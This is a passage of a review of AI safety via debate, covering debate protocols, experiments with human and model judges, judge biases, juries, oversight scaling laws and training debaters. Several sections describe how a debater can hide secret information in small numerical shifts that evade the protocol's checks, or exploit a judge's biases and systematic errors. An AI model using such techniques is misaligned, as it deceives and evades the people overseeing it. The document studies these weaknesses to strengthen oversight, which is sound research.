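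Barnes suspected that the honest debaters in her physics experiments could have done better by using more independent lines of evidence. She also mentioned translation as a possible counterexample. A model that has learned to translate without seeing any translated texts may translate a sentence correctly but have no short, stable argument for its translation. To test how common such cases are, Pfau proposed debates on questions such as whether a textbook uses one theorem to prove another, with the proof shown to the debaters but not the judge. It is unclear what would count as independent evidence there, because the debaters would have to argue about which proof is more natural.

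Brown-Cohen and Irving argued in 2025 that enough independent evidence always allows a stable argument. In their ideal case, Bob believes each subclaim with 90 per cent probability and should therefore believe the main claim with, say, 95 per cent. The corrected definition of stability doesn't guarantee this increase. Suppose a claim needs two out of three pieces of evidence. Bob can believe each piece with 90 per cent probability but assume that pieces always fail in pairs, which leaves the claim at only 85 per cent. Independence doesn't prevent this, because the definition allows for every pattern of errors. Alice is better protected if the claim fails only when many pieces fail together.

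The two protocols also don't take into account whether debaters can tell where a flaw is, which might distinguish good long arguments from bad ones. In a sound mathematical proof, both debaters may be able to see quickly whether a step is wrong, whereas neither can tell which range of numbers contains a factor. Barnes hopes for rules that accept the first kind of argument and reject the second. Bob's random check can't do this because he picks subclaims without using what he knows about where the flaw might be. Brown-Cohen and colleagues instead suggest requiring debaters to prove mathematical subclaims in Lean and to debate only the claims that rest on uncertain evidence.

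### Right verdicts that carry something else

Even if the judge always reaches the right verdict, Alice may have several honest ways to argue for it, and her choice among them can serve another purpose. *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* (Holland, Zhu and Xue, 2026) gives the example of a debate about whether a bridge is unsafe. Alice can prove that it is with evidence that also suggests neglected maintenance was to blame, which nobody asked the judge to decide.

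They analyse this mathematically in the version of doubly-efficient debate that Brown-Cohen and colleagues designed for noisy human judgement. In this version, the same question can get a different answer each time it is asked. Alice reports the probability of a yes answer at each step, and Bob can challenge any report.

Alice's reports can't be perfectly accurate, so the judge must allow some error. In the least sensitive case covered by the theorem, the tolerance is about 0.17 percentage points. Alice can use this margin to transmit a secret bit, such as whether neglect damaged the bridge. She adds a tiny amount to every report if the bit is 1 and subtracts it if the bit is 0. If the shift is below about 0.04 percentage points, an honest Bob will almost never catch her, and her chance of winning stays within about 1.3 percentage points of the probability that the procedure would accept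 her claim anyway.

One shifted report reveals almost nothing, but the information in the record grows at least in proportion to the square of the shift times the number of steps, until it includes a substantial part of the secret. For a shift of 0.04 points, that product reaches 1 after about 5.8 million steps. So information leaks slowly through numerical reports, and only at steps whose outcome is uncertain. The theorem measures only how much information is in the record, and a human judge might not notice that information or be influenced by it.

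Holland and colleagues propose letting Bob challenge a steady drift over the last *W* reports as well as a single bad report. A constant shift is easier to detect over many reports because random errors tend to cancel out, so a window four times as long can detect a shift half as large. Under this rule, an honest Alice with a true claim still wins at least 60 per cent of the time, while an Alice who shifts her reports by a detectable amount wins less than 1 per cent of the time.

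This adds work for the judge, who must check every report in the window. A window as long as the whole debate would leave almost no room for this leak, but she would then be checking every step, which the protocol was supposed to make unnecessary. Alice could also switch between raising and lowering her reports in a pattern that depends on the secret. Her average error would stay near zero, so the drift test would not detect the pattern. Holland and colleagues claim only to limit the strategy they studied.

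Their result leaves the earlier guarantees about verdicts intact, since Alice's answer is still right and her reports are accurate enough to pass. But it shows that those guarantees don't cover everything a debater might do with its arguments. The proof applies only to doubly-efficient debate, but prover-estimator debate and the October 2026 protocol also let Alice choose how to split a claim, which seems to give her more freedom than a small error in a number does. Brown-Cohen and colleagues list information hidden in subclaims as one of their own protocol's open problems.

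## Do debates help weaker judges reach the right answer?

The theorems about debate assume very strong debaters and a judge who settles the last disputed point correctly. Researchers have also tested the simpler question of whether real judges choose the right answer more often after reading a debate. The debaters were people or language models, and in nearly all of these tests they had not been trained on the judge's verdicts, so the results are evidence about the oversight claim but not the honesty claim.

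### How to create a gap and measure what debate adds

A test needs questions with known answers and a judge who is worse at them than the debaters. Researchers can create this gap by letting only the debaters read a text, or by showing everyone the same material and using a weaker model as the judge.

Researchers then compare debate with simpler ways of using the same judge. In direct answering, the judge gets no help, so the comparison shows what the debaters contribute. If there is a hidden text, researchers can also let her read it to see how well she does with full information. In consultancy, one person or model argues for a single answer without an opponent. The judge still hears from someone better informed, so this comparison shows what the opponent adds.

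Michael, Mahdi and colleagues (2023), in *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts*, designed consultancy as a worst case of RLHF, in which a model argues for falsehoods that the human can't recognise. They assigned the consultant the wrong answer half the time. This makes consultancy easy to beat, because believing every consultant gives a judge only 50 per cent accuracy. In open consultancy, a milder version, the model argues for whichever answer it thinks is correct.

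### Arguments about a story the judge could open

The early experiments used QuALITY, a set of multiple-choice questions about long texts, many of them science-fiction stories of about 5,000 words. For *Single-Turn Debate Does Not Help Humans Answer Hard Reading-Comprehension Questions*, Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues (2022) paid 14 writers to argue for right and wrong answers. Each argument was limited to 500 characters and three quotations. Then 194 online workers had 90 seconds to choose between two answers. They could open the story but didn't have time to read it all.

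The quotations made the workers more accurate, but the arguments did not help. Workers did best when they saw the story and the quotations without any arguments. In a survey afterwards, a quarter of them said they mistrusted the arguments.

The writers had not responded to each other, so the group tried again with counter-arguments in *Two-Turn Debate Doesn't Help Humans Answer Hard Reading Comprehension Questions* (Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues, 2022). They gave the 16 best judges from a trial five minutes per judgement. When the judges had only the story and the quotations, they were right 74.8 per cent of the time, wrong 17.5 per cent of the time, and abstained otherwise. When they also had the arguments and counter-arguments, they were right 72.2 per cent of the time and wrong 20.7 per cent. The difference was not statistically significant, and it nearly disappeared when judges had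 a stronger incentive to abstain if unsure.

### Debates about a hidden story

Michael and colleagues used QuALITY too, but their judges saw only the debaters' arguments and short quotations from the story that the software had verified. The 19 participants included 12 students from New York University's debate team. Judges could question the debaters and decide when to stop, but they lost points for every extra round.

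Judges were right in 84 per cent of 154 debates and 74 per cent of 96 consultancies (p = 0.04). Debates were also shorter, averaging 2.7 rounds compared with 4.0 for consultancies, and revealed only about 3.5 per cent of the story.

Much of the difference came from dishonest human consultants, who fooled the judge 40 per cent of the time. In about half of the consultancies that ended in a wrong verdict, the judge had failed to get the key evidence from a dishonest consultant. In a debate, the opponent can quote that evidence. The comparison is imperfect because the researchers added consultancy four months after the debates had started, and the group of participants had changed by then.

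The benefit disappeared when GPT-4 replaced the human debaters. GPT-4 often repeated quotations and argued unconvincingly for wrong answers. When it acted as a consultant, judges chose the right answer 87 per cent of the time when it argued for the wrong one, and 74 per cent when it argued for the right one.

Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024), in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, got better results from language models by selecting their arguments. GPT-4 Turbo wrote 16 versions of each argument, and a second model without access to the story picked the most persuasive. Debates and consultancies both ran for three rounds and at most 900 words. The two studies of hidden QuALITY stories compare as follows:

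| Year | Who argued | Who judged | Judge without help | Consultancy | Debate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | People | People | Not measured | 74% | 84% |
| 2023 | GPT-4 | People | Not measured | 80% | 78% |
| 2024 | GPT-4 Turbo, best of 16 | People | 60% | 78% | 88% |
| 2024 | GPT-4 Turbo, best of 16 | GPT-4 Turbo | 48% | 54% | 76% |

The model judge scored 54 per cent in consultancy, close to what it would have scored by believing every consultant. This weak baseline can't fully explain debate's advantage, because debate also beat direct answering by 28 points for both kinds of judge. The model judge scored 92.5 per cent when it could read the story.

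Khan and colleagues also ran a tournament between 20 debaters, made from four language models with different amounts of selection. Debaters that won more often gained more from defending the right answer instead of the wrong one. Judges were more accurate when two copies of a stronger debater argued against each other. In consultancy, by contrast, more persuasive consultants made judges less accurate.

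This is encouraging for debate, since training debaters on judges' verdicts would reward persuasiveness. But picking the best of 16 arguments only finds tactics the model already uses, whereas long training might find new ones. Khan and colleagues also point out that their models had been tuned to be honest, which may have made them weak at defending wrong answers.

### Nine tasks, with and without hidden information

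In 2024, Kenton and colleagues tested whether these results extend beyond reading stories. They took 128 questions from each of nine collections. Three collections came with a text hidden from the judge. Five had no hidden text and covered subjects such as mathematics, logic and science. The last combined questions with images that everyone could see. Gemini 1.5 Pro argued both sides and also served as a judge. Three weaker models judged all the questions except those with images.

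Debate beat consultancy on all three kinds of task, but its advantage over direct answering depended on the hidden text:

- **Hidden text:** Debate helped every judge except the weakest, Gemma 7B. Even so, all of them did better when they could read the text themselves.
- **No hidden text:** GPT-3.5 gained a little from debate, and Gemini 1.0 Pro showed no significant difference. Gemma 7B did worse than when it answered alone, and so did Gemini 1.5 Pro when it judged debates between copies of itself.
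- **Images:** Debate made no significant difference.

Extra rounds didn't help, and neither did choosing the best of four arguments. Stronger debaters made judges somewhat more accurate when a text was hidden from the judge, but there was no clear trend on tasks without a hidden text. The relationship between persuasiveness and accuracy that Khan and colleagues found may therefore be partly specific to debates about stories the judge can't read.

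Kenton and colleagues also let the model choose which answer to argue for. It chose correctly on 88 per cent of the questions with a hidden text and 84 per cent of the text questions without one. In open consultancy, judges mostly accepted its choice whether it was right or wrong. Judges who do this score well when the model is usually right, and open consultancy did beat debate on accuracy on the hidden-text tasks. But their decisions would be a poor training signal, because the model would get about as much reward for its mistakes as for its correct answers. When the model had an opponent, judges rejected far more of the wrong choices, but also some right ones.

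### A critic who is free to agree

In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) studied this training signal directly, with newer models and no hidden text. A proposer writes a solution to a problem and argues for it. A critic, the same model in a different role, agrees or disagrees and gives reasons. A weaker model then judges whether the solution is correct. Neither the proposer nor the critic has to defend a position it judges false, so the comparison with open consultancy is fairer than the earlier ones with assigned answers.

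The team used 976 problems from programming competitions and the 120 evaluation puzzles of ARC-AGI-2. In an ARC puzzle, the solver works out a rule from a few pairs of coloured grids and applies it to a new grid. Hidden tests determine whether a program is correct, and an ARC answer has to match the right grid exactly.

The team scored judges by macro-F1 because accuracy would be misleading here. If 74 per cent of solutions are correct, a judge that approves all of them is 74 per cent accurate but useless for training. F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, and macro-F1 is the average of the judge's F1 for correct solutions and its F1 for incorrect ones. The judge that approves everything would get 0.85 for correct solutions and 0 for incorrect ones, giving it a macro-F1 of about 0.43.

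The table gives the change from open consultancy to debate in hundredths of a point of macro-F1, with 95 per cent confidence intervals:

| Debater and judge | Task | Share each solves alone | Effect of debate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B and Qwen3.5-35B | Code | 74% and 65% | +14.0 (10.5 to 17.8) |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash | ARC | 63% and 13% | +14.0 (6.1 to 22.7) |
| Claude Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.5 | ARC | 61% and 29% | +15.7 (6.2 to 25.8) |
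| gpt-oss-120B and gpt-oss-20B | Code | 68% and 59% | +1.4 (−0.9 to 3.7) |
| Qwen3.5-35B and Qwen3-4B | Code | 65% and 52% | −0.2 (−3.4 to 3.1) |

Debate clearly helped three pairings and had no detectable effect on the other two. The experiment could have missed a gain of up to about three points for gpt-oss or five for the smaller Qwen pair, but not one close to the gains in the other three pairings.

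Where debate helped, judges' approval rate for wrong solutions fell by 7 to 10 percentage points, and they rejected about as many correct ones as before. Reducing wrong approvals is more valuable for training than reducing wrong rejections, because rewarding a flawed solution reinforces flawed reasoning, while rejecting a correct one only withholds some reward.

Adding a second adviser that didn't critique the first had no such benefit. With two independent consultants on the programming problems, the larger Qwen pair showed no significant gain over one consultant, and the smaller pair did 5.6 points worse. So the benefit probably did not come from the extra computation.

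### When does the critic help?

Elasky and colleagues attribute the split to whether two conditions both hold. The critic must be better at telling correct solutions from incorrect ones than the judge is with only the problem and the solution, and the judge must check the critic's claims instead of just repeating them.

In the two pairings without a benefit, the critic had little or no advantage over the judge at this classification. It led by only 0.7 points in the smaller Qwen pair and was slightly behind in the gpt-oss pair. It isn't enough for a model to be better at checking solutions than at writing them, since that was true in all five pairings.

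To find out whether judges did their own checking, the team reviewed samples of the transcripts that ended in a correct verdict. It counted how often the judge had worked something out for itself, for example by running through a test case:

| Judge | Consultancy | Debate |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-35B | 99% | 98% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 88% | 91% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 100% | 100% |
| gpt-oss-20B | 82% | 31% |
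| Qwen3-4B | 67% | 53% |

When a critic was present, gpt-oss-20B mostly stopped checking and summarised what the two sides had claimed. With such a judge, adding a critic may therefore reduce scrutiny.

The two conditions failed in the same two pairings, so the comparison can't show which of them matters, or whether both do. Five pairings are also too few to establish a rule, as Elasky and colleagues acknowledge.

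The evidence for the first condition is stronger because the team also tested it within a single pairing. They kept the transcripts from Qwen3.5-122B and changed only the judge, from the 35B model to a copy of the 122B model. The judge's macro-F1 rose from 0.692 to 0.805 in consultancy, but only from 0.833 to 0.837 in debate. Debate's advantage fell from 14.0 points to 3.3 because the stronger judge could find most of what the critic pointed out without its help.

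The size of the gain also depends on the judge's instructions. The original prompt told the judge to be sceptical of the proposer's defence and to work through an example. With a simpler prompt, the 35B judge did much better in consultancy, and debate's advantage fell to 7.3 points. About half of the original effect for this pairing therefore came from a prompt that hurt the judge's performance in consultancy.

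A developer could test the first condition before using debate, as the paper recommends, but only with a set of solutions already known to be right or wrong. Such a set would be hard to build for a report on a wage subsidy, and debate is most needed where no such set exists.

### One critique did nearly all the work

Elasky and colleagues also ran a short version of the debate, in which the judge saw only the solution and the critic's opening statement. For the three pairings that benefited from debate, the short version worked as well as the full one, and the two led to the same verdict in 94 to 99 per cent of cases. The judge's macro-F1 was within three points of the critic's.

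The short version is the sensible choice for labelling solutions because it costs less. But these results are weak evidence for debate as Irving and colleagues proposed it, because their theory relies on a chain of replies that narrows a dispute until the judge can settle it, and the chain made no difference in these experiments. Since the judges ended up about as accurate as the critic, a developer could also have used the critic's verdict instead of the judge's.

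The judge is needed when the critic might be lying. These critics were free to say what they believed, and their training did not reward misleading the judge. A dishonest critic could invent a fault in a correct solution, and the proposer would need to reply to expose it. Michael and colleagues found signs that replies matter when some debaters lie. In a quarter of the debates that ended in a wrong verdict, the judge had stopped after one round, before anyone could answer the false claims. Elasky and colleagues leave open whether longer debates are useful for training.

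### How success changes as the gap grows

Most of these studies compare a few judges and debaters. Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, tried to measure how oversight changes with the difference in ability. They treat it as a game between a guard, which does the overseeing, and an opponent that tries to get past it. Each model gets separate ratings for the two roles on the Elo scale used in chess. If the guard's rating is *G* and the opponent's is *H*, then

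probability that the guard wins = 1 / (1 + 10^((*H* − *G*)/400))

With equal ratings, the guard wins half the time. If it is 400 points behind, it wins about 9 per cent of the time.

In their version of debate, the judge is the guard and the debaters are the opponents. The team ran three-round debates on 20 questions from each of four collections, including QuALITY. It then compared each model's ratings in the game with its general ability, as measured by Chatbot Arena, a public ranking based on people's preferences between models' answers.

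On three of the four collections, more capable models were better judges but no better as debaters. On the fourth, ability made little difference in either role. Engels and colleagues consider this promising, because more capable debaters were no better at defeating the judge. But more capable models also know more of the answers without help, so part of the judges' improvement may come from that knowledge rather than from debate. In another game that Engels and colleagues studied, ability helped the model hiding a flaw in a program more than the model looking for it.

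The team then estimated how well oversight would work in stages, with a trusted model overseeing a slightly stronger one, which oversees the next. Every stage has to succeed, so the probabilities multiply. With the best number of stages and a total gap of 400 points in general ability, the estimates were:

| Game | Estimated success |
|---|---|
| Debate | 51.7% |
| Mafia, a party game about finding a hidden killer | 13.5% |
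| Finding a hidden flaw in code | 10.0% |
| Stopping a simulated escape by an AI system | 9.4% |

Debate scores higher than the other games mostly because of its rules. A judge who tosses a coin wins half of all debates, while a random player almost never wins the other games. The estimate for debate is therefore less than two percentage points better than chance. It is also an extrapolation, since the models in the study were at most 274 points apart. The study gives a useful method for measuring oversight, but its estimate for debate doesn't justify expecting debate to succeed across a large gap.

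### Why the studies disagree

The studies conflict less than their titles suggest, because they measured different things. Parrish and colleagues let their judges open the story, so a judge could look for the answer instead of weighing the arguments. Debate helped in the studies by Michael and colleagues and Khan and colleagues, where judges could not open the story. Kenton and colleagues found the same contrast between tasks in a single study.

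Debate's advantage also depends on the baseline. Debate almost always beats a consultant who lies half the time, but it beats a judge working alone much less often. Some of its advantage may come from the judge hearing both sides. In *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024), where the debaters did learn from verdicts, judges got 82.5 per cent of the easier questions right with debate and 82.2 per cent when they read two consultants side by side.

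The weak results of Kenton and colleagues on tasks without hidden text are harder to reconcile with the large gains in 2026. The later models were far more capable, and the later tasks were harder for the judges. In the 2024 debates, one side always had to defend a wrong answer, so half of what the judge read was an attempt to mislead it, while the critic in 2026 could agree with a correct solution. Elasky and colleagues don't claim to have resolved the disagreement, and no study has varied these factors one at a time.

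### Is a hidden text a fair substitute for better reasoning?

Hiding the text from the judge is a reasonable model of some oversight problems. Nobody will read all 300 pages of the wage subsidy report and the analysis logs behind it, so a judge has to rely on others to show her the important passages. Judges who saw 3.5 per cent of a story were in a similar position, and they reached the right answer 84 per cent of the time.

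But the judges in these experiments could have answered most of the questions themselves if they had been allowed to read the story. They lacked information, which the debaters supplied. In the first study by Parrish and colleagues, the quotations helped but the arguments did not, which suggests that much of the benefit can come from finding the right passage. A system that reasons better than its judge creates a different problem, because the judge may be unable to follow the argument even with all the evidence.

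Certified quotations also give the judge evidence she can trust completely. Khan and colleagues note that without them, a dishonest debater could invent a different story in which the wrong answer is true. In an argument about whether two groups of firms are comparable, the judge has no equivalent evidence. Debates about a short story are also unlikely to produce the obfuscated arguments that defeated honest debaters in the physics experiments, because an opponent who has read the story can usually find the passage that contradicts a lie.

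The ARC puzzles come closer to testing a real gap in reasoning ability. The judge, Gemini 3 Flash, could solve only about one in eight by itself, yet a critic made it much better at rejecting wrong solutions. But the judge could still test a proposed rule against the puzzle's example grids. Debates about policy or research would need some comparable way to check a claim, and none of these experiments tested tasks that lack one.

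## What if the human judge is biased?

All three proposals rely on people to judge something small correctly: how to split a question, which of two short answers is better, or who is right about the last disputed point in a debate. A model can make these judgements instead, but developers train that model on human judgements or check it against them. *AI alignment is a human problem* (Voudouris, Roberts-Gaal and colleagues, 2026) argues that human judgement enters every stage of alignment training, from choosing the data to auditing the finished system, and that researchers have hardly examined the cognitive and social side of that judgement.

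*Cognitive Science*, a research agenda from the UK government's AI Security Institute, lists reasons why human judgements may be systematically wrong: prior beliefs, limited attention, cognitive biases, flawed reasoning and moral blind spots.

### Why more votes can make an error worse

Suppose each judge has a 60 per cent chance of answering a question correctly, independently of the others. A majority vote of 25 such judges is right about 85 per cent of the time. But if the question misleads 60 per cent of people, a majority vote is wrong about 85 per cent of the time. Voting favours the answer most people tend to give, so it reduces random mistakes but makes errors more likely when most judges share a false belief.

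Training adds to the problem because it rewards debaters for finding such errors. Suppose judges are wrong about only one question in a hundred, but always about the same kind of question. A debater that learns the pattern could steer every debate towards a question of that kind.

### Can a debate correct a mistaken belief?

*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, October 2026) reports experiments with 507 people. It is an extended version of a paper accepted at the machine-learning conference NeurIPS. The researchers chose ten scientific and technical topics that most people know little about, and recruited roughly equal numbers of participants with true and false general beliefs about a topic.

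Participants chose between a true and a false statement, read a debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5, and chose again. Each debater had three turns of up to 100 words. Other participants questioned a single copy instead, in a format called consultancy. For the topic of controlled nuclear fusion, the true statement was that the Joint European Torus, an experimental reactor, released a record 59 megajoules, and the false one was that it never sustained a reaction. Someone who believes that nobody has achieved controlled fusion is likely to accept the false statement.

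| Procedure | Right before | Right after | Adjusted p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consultancy | 51.3% | 48.8% | 1.0 |
| Debate | 41.3% | 57.6% | 0.028 |
| Debate, then a question on a related point | 50.6% | 58.4% | 1.0 |
| Debate, with a majority vote of several judges | 43.1% | 62.5% | 0.028 |
| Debate, with votes weighted by confidence | 45.8% | 65.3% | 0.028 |

The gain from debate is statistically significant, but the final accuracy is low for a choice between two statements. The percentages correspond to 38 correct answers from 92 judges before the debate and 53 after it, and random guessing would produce at least 53 correct answers about 9 per cent of the time. The judges also started below chance, so a debate that only made them forget their earlier views and guess would have raised their accuracy from 41.3 to 50 per cent, more than half of the gain.

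The consultancy group started at 51.3 per cent, so it had no such deficit to make up. The groups' final accuracy differed by about nine points, which could easily be chance in groups of this size. The experiment is therefore some evidence that debate can correct mistaken beliefs, and weaker evidence that it does so better than consultancy.

Carro and colleagues also claim that the benefit carries over to related questions. For instance, someone who reads a debate about American policy on supersonic flight might then judge a statement about a supersonic airliner's accident more accurately. Their evidence is that accuracy on the related question (58.4 per cent) was close to accuracy on the question debated. But the 58.4 per cent was not significantly above chance, and the uncertainty interval for the difference between the two figures runs from 15 points in one direction to 13 in the other,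 so the data are consistent with both full transfer and no transfer.

The judges' confidence was more informative. Among people who had read a debate, 61.3 per cent of all judgements were correct, compared with 75 per cent of those made with a confidence of at least 85 out of 100. A developer could train only on these confident judgements, but would have to discard nearly three quarters of the total. But this would not filter out a bias that makes people confidently wrong, and consultancy did raise participants' confidence without making them more accurate.

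### Why the models gained less

Carro and colleagues ran the same debates past weaker language models. Six of them, judging without any instruction about what to believe, scored as follows:

| Judge | Right before | Right after |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 92.9% | 96.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 91.8% | 91.3% |
| GPT-5.2 | 84.8% | 90.4% |
| GPT-4o | 86.4% | 84.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 85.3% | 78.9% |
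| Gemma-3-4B | 72.3% | 47.5% |

Only the gain for GPT-5.2 and the loss for Gemma were statistically significant. Most of these models probably knew the facts from their training data, so they had little to learn from a debate. Five of the six were still far more accurate after the debate than the human judges. The contrast in the paper's title is about which judges improved, so it doesn't show that people are better judges.

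The researchers also tried to give models false beliefs by writing them into the instructions. With a false belief, Claude Sonnet 4's accuracy fell from 13.1 per cent before a debate to 8.1 per cent afterwards, whereas Gemini 2.5 Pro's rose from 3.5 to 20.2 per cent. It is hard to say what these figures measure, because the instructions told the model to answer from the assigned point of view but also to change its mind if the debate gave it strong reasons. A model that kept its answer may just have been playing the assigned role. Model judges also have weaknesses of their own, and Kenton and colleagues found that the critic easily swayed a deliberately weakened one.

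### When one debater plays to a bias

The debaters in that study did not know what the judge believed and were not instructed to exploit her. *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* (Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues, 2026) tested what happens when a debater does try to exploit a common bias.

They used four short detective stories with known culprits. One debater accused the culprit, and the other accused the innocent suspect whom most readers of the story had thought guilty. Both debaters had the whole story, while the judge had only their six speeches. For each story, the team produced one ordinary debate and 16 in which one side's arguments followed a style designed to exploit one of four biases, such as the tendency to trust longer answers. The style favoured the truth in half of these debates. Each of 369 participants then judged one of the 68 debates.

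On average, the manipulation moved verdicts 8.6 percentage points towards the side that used it (95 per cent confidence interval 2.9 to 14.2). In an evenly balanced case, that side would win about 59 per cent of the time instead of 50. The estimates for the four biases ranged from 7.1 to 11.1 points, but none was statistically significant on its own.

When asked afterwards, only 30 per cent of judges correctly said which side was biased, and only 11 per cent identified the type of bias. Judges who had identified the biased side chose it 48 per cent of the time, compared with 63 per cent for the others. Noticing the bias may have protected them, but judges who already disbelieved a debater may also have been quicker to call it biased.

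Speaking order seemed to matter more than the manipulation. Judges were right 63 per cent of the time when the truthful side spoke first and 41 per cent when it spoke second, so the first speaker won about six times in ten either way. But the order never changed within a story, and there were only four stories, so the first speakers may have had the more convincing suspects.

The word "compromised" in the title is too strong, given how the team selected debates. They kept a manipulated debate only if it changed the verdict of at least one of six model judges in the intended direction and of none in the other. This filter is reasonable for finding out whether a weakness exists, since training would also select for arguments that work, but it gives little evidence of how often ordinary debates would have this effect.

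The other feature, which matters more for debate, is that Liu and colleagues rewrote only the manipulated side's speeches, to keep the comparison clean. The opponent therefore never replied to the manipulated arguments, and could not point out that a long speech contained nothing new. Debate relies on that kind of reply. The experiment shows that hearing two sides doesn't by itself protect a judge, but it did not test whether an opponent who answers the manipulation would protect her.

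### Do juries help?

In a paper on judge hacking, Voudouris, Witte and Akata (2026) argue that a judge's systematic errors could let dishonest debaters win. They suggest diverse juries as a possible remedy, but warn that a larger panel won't help if its members share a bias.

In Carro and colleagues' study, human judges did best, at 65.3 per cent accuracy, when their votes were combined and weighted by confidence. Most of that improvement came from the debate rather than the vote. Individual judges in the pooled data were right 61.3 per cent of the time after reading a debate. A simple majority vote added about one point, and weighting by confidence added another three. The researchers calculated the votes afterwards from judgements they had already collected. Letting the judges talk to one another did not improve accuracy, which was 63.0 per cent before the discussion and 62.2 per cent after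 it.

Panels of three or seven copies of Claude Sonnet 4 produced no significant gain with either kind of vote. The experiment's design partly explains this. The researchers gave the false belief to a majority in half the panels, and a vote among copies of one model tends to return whatever most of them were told. Forcing three copies to agree lowered accuracy from 49.0 to 44.0 per cent. In these single-model panels, a judge who alone held the right belief gave in more often than one who alone held the wrong belief.

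Discussion did help panels of seven judges drawn from different models, raising accuracy from 58.3 to 64.3 per cent. But these judges also had different personas in their instructions, so the gain may not come from the mix of models. Carro and colleagues did not test voting in diverse panels, the version of a jury that the theory supports best.

The reason for wanting diversity is easiest to see in a formula given in *SLMJury* (2026), a study of small language models as judges. If each of *K* judges errs with probability *e*, and the correlation between two judges' errors is *c*, the variance of the panel's error is proportional to

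*e*(1 − *e*) × (1 + (*K* − 1)*c*) / *K*

When *c* is 0, the variance shrinks towards zero as the panel grows, but when *c* is 0.6, it never falls below 60 per cent of a single judge's variance. In that study, the best of ten three-model juries was right 89.61 per cent of the time, compared with 89.55 per cent for the best single model.

Combining people with models is more promising because their errors are less correlated, but two studies found no clear gain from it. On difficult oversight tasks, Shi and colleagues found that the errors of human committees and a model had a correlation of 0.41, compared with 0.60 for two models. A perfect rule for choosing between the human answer and the model's would have been right on 78 per cent of the items, about 13 points more than the model alone. None of the rules they tried came close to that. Across 260 combinations of tasks and methods, even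 the best rule for each was on average 0.3 points worse than using the better of the two sources alone. Carro and colleagues also had people discuss a debate with two models, and the gain was small and not statistically significant.

### Can judges be trained or helped?

Liu and colleagues suggest giving judges a checklist, so that they assess the evidence, the logic and the replies to counterarguments before they decide, but they did not test this. They point to courts, where such aids have reduced the variation between judges' decisions. That doesn't show that a checklist would reduce a bias that all the judges share.

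A checklist might tell judges to look for physical evidence. The participants who focused on it in their written explanations, rather than on motive or opportunity, were right 77 per cent of the time, compared with 46 per cent for the others. Those who focused on physical evidence may have been more careful readers to begin with, so telling everyone to do so might not have the same effect.

Giving judges more time and material can strengthen a bias. In *Confirmation Bias* (2026), Recchia, Mangat and colleagues showed 106 people GPT-4's answers to 48 questions about law, surgery and Lojban, an artificial language. Participants knew that the answers were mostly right, and spent about 20 minutes researching each one online. Their confidence in an answer rose during the research even when it was wrong, though less than when it was right. Several explained that they had found nothing to contradict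 the answer.

Half the participants also received research questions written by GPT-4 to help them check its answer. They were right 73 per cent of the time, compared with 74 per cent for the other participants and 75 per cent for GPT-4. In the cases where GPT-4 was wrong, experts thought that only 39 per cent of the suggested questions were likely to lead a layperson towards the truth. Recchia and colleagues did not test full debates, in which an opponent would have a reason to look for the contradiction that participants missed.

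Shi and colleagues found a similar problem. People working without help were right on about 37 per cent of the items that the model got wrong. When a model offered them three possible answers, that fell to 21 per cent, although their accuracy over all items hardly changed. This kind of help makes the human judge more like the model and removes much of the independent judgement she was consulted for.

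### Keeping the judge away from questions she gets wrong

Even if nobody can remove a judge's bias, the rules of debate might stop it from deciding the outcome. In UK AISI's *Dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight* (2025), Geoffrey Irving assumes that people are wrong on at most a small share ε of questions, but that nobody knows which ones. Asking more people doesn't correct these errors, so the debate has to avoid depending on them.

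Suppose Alice defends a claim, Bob attacks it, and ε is 1 per cent. Bob may choose any set of questions that makes up no more than 1 per cent of all questions. Whenever the debate would put one of them to a person, he can replace that person's answer with any answer he likes. If Alice can still win, her argument would also survive human errors on those questions. If both debaters have unlimited ability, she can win if and only if she has an argument that no such set of errors could overturn. An honest Alice loses if her case depends on a few answers, as with the stability requirement in prover-estimator debate.

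Bob can't write a list covering every possible question, so a saved copy of him makes the choice. Before the debate, the judge tests the copy on a random sample of questions to check that it doesn't reject too many. During the debate, the same copy decides each time whether Bob may overwrite an answer.

The difficulty is in the phrase "all questions". People may be 99 per cent reliable on the questions they normally meet, but trained debaters could end their debates on strange questions that all fall within the remaining 1 per cent. Developers can instead count errors among the questions that trained debaters ask, which they can observe, but they then have to assume that people are reliable on those questions too.

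Wei Dai asked how to measure the error rate when many of these questions have no answer key. One suggestion in reply was to have larger teams of experts spend more time on a sample. Another was to raise ε until the system stops making progress on useful work and then lower it slightly, which sets ε by what keeps the system useful rather than by how often people are wrong.

He also worried that Bob could reject every answer that matters to a particular dispute. The small questions that bear on whether a wage subsidy raised employment, for example, are a tiny fraction of the questions a person might face. If Bob can choose his 1 per cent after hearing the topic, he can overwrite the answers to all of them, and Alice loses even if the subsidy worked.

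## What happens when models are trained by debating?

Untrained debaters may never discover an unusual kind of argument that fools the judge. But if an argument fools the judge once in a thousand debates, training can teach debaters to use it routinely. Kenton and colleagues at Google DeepMind suspect that strong optimisation against any fixed source of reward, however intelligent, will find its flaws unless something in the training prevents this. In August 2026, they reported testing whether an opponent could prevent it.

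Training also changes the measure of success to whether Alice's answers improve, since users get only her opening answer. The DeepMind team therefore doesn't require Bob, the critic, to be honest. It compares him to a lawyer who argues one side as strongly as possible, whether or not it is right.

### The first success, with hidden stories

Arnesen, Rein and Michael at New York University had trained debaters two years earlier, in *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy*. Their debaters argued about questions on the QuALITY stories, which the debaters could read and the judge could not. A previous attempt to train debaters on such questions had not made judges significantly more accurate.

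The team started with Llama3-8B, a small open model, and had it imitate transcripts of debates by people and by GPT-4. The model then debated against copies of itself. At each turn it wrote two alternative speeches for the same side, and the debate continued separately from each. The value of a speech was the judge's average confidence in that side at the end of the debates that followed. Training taught the model to prefer the better speech in each pair, and more strongly when the difference was large:

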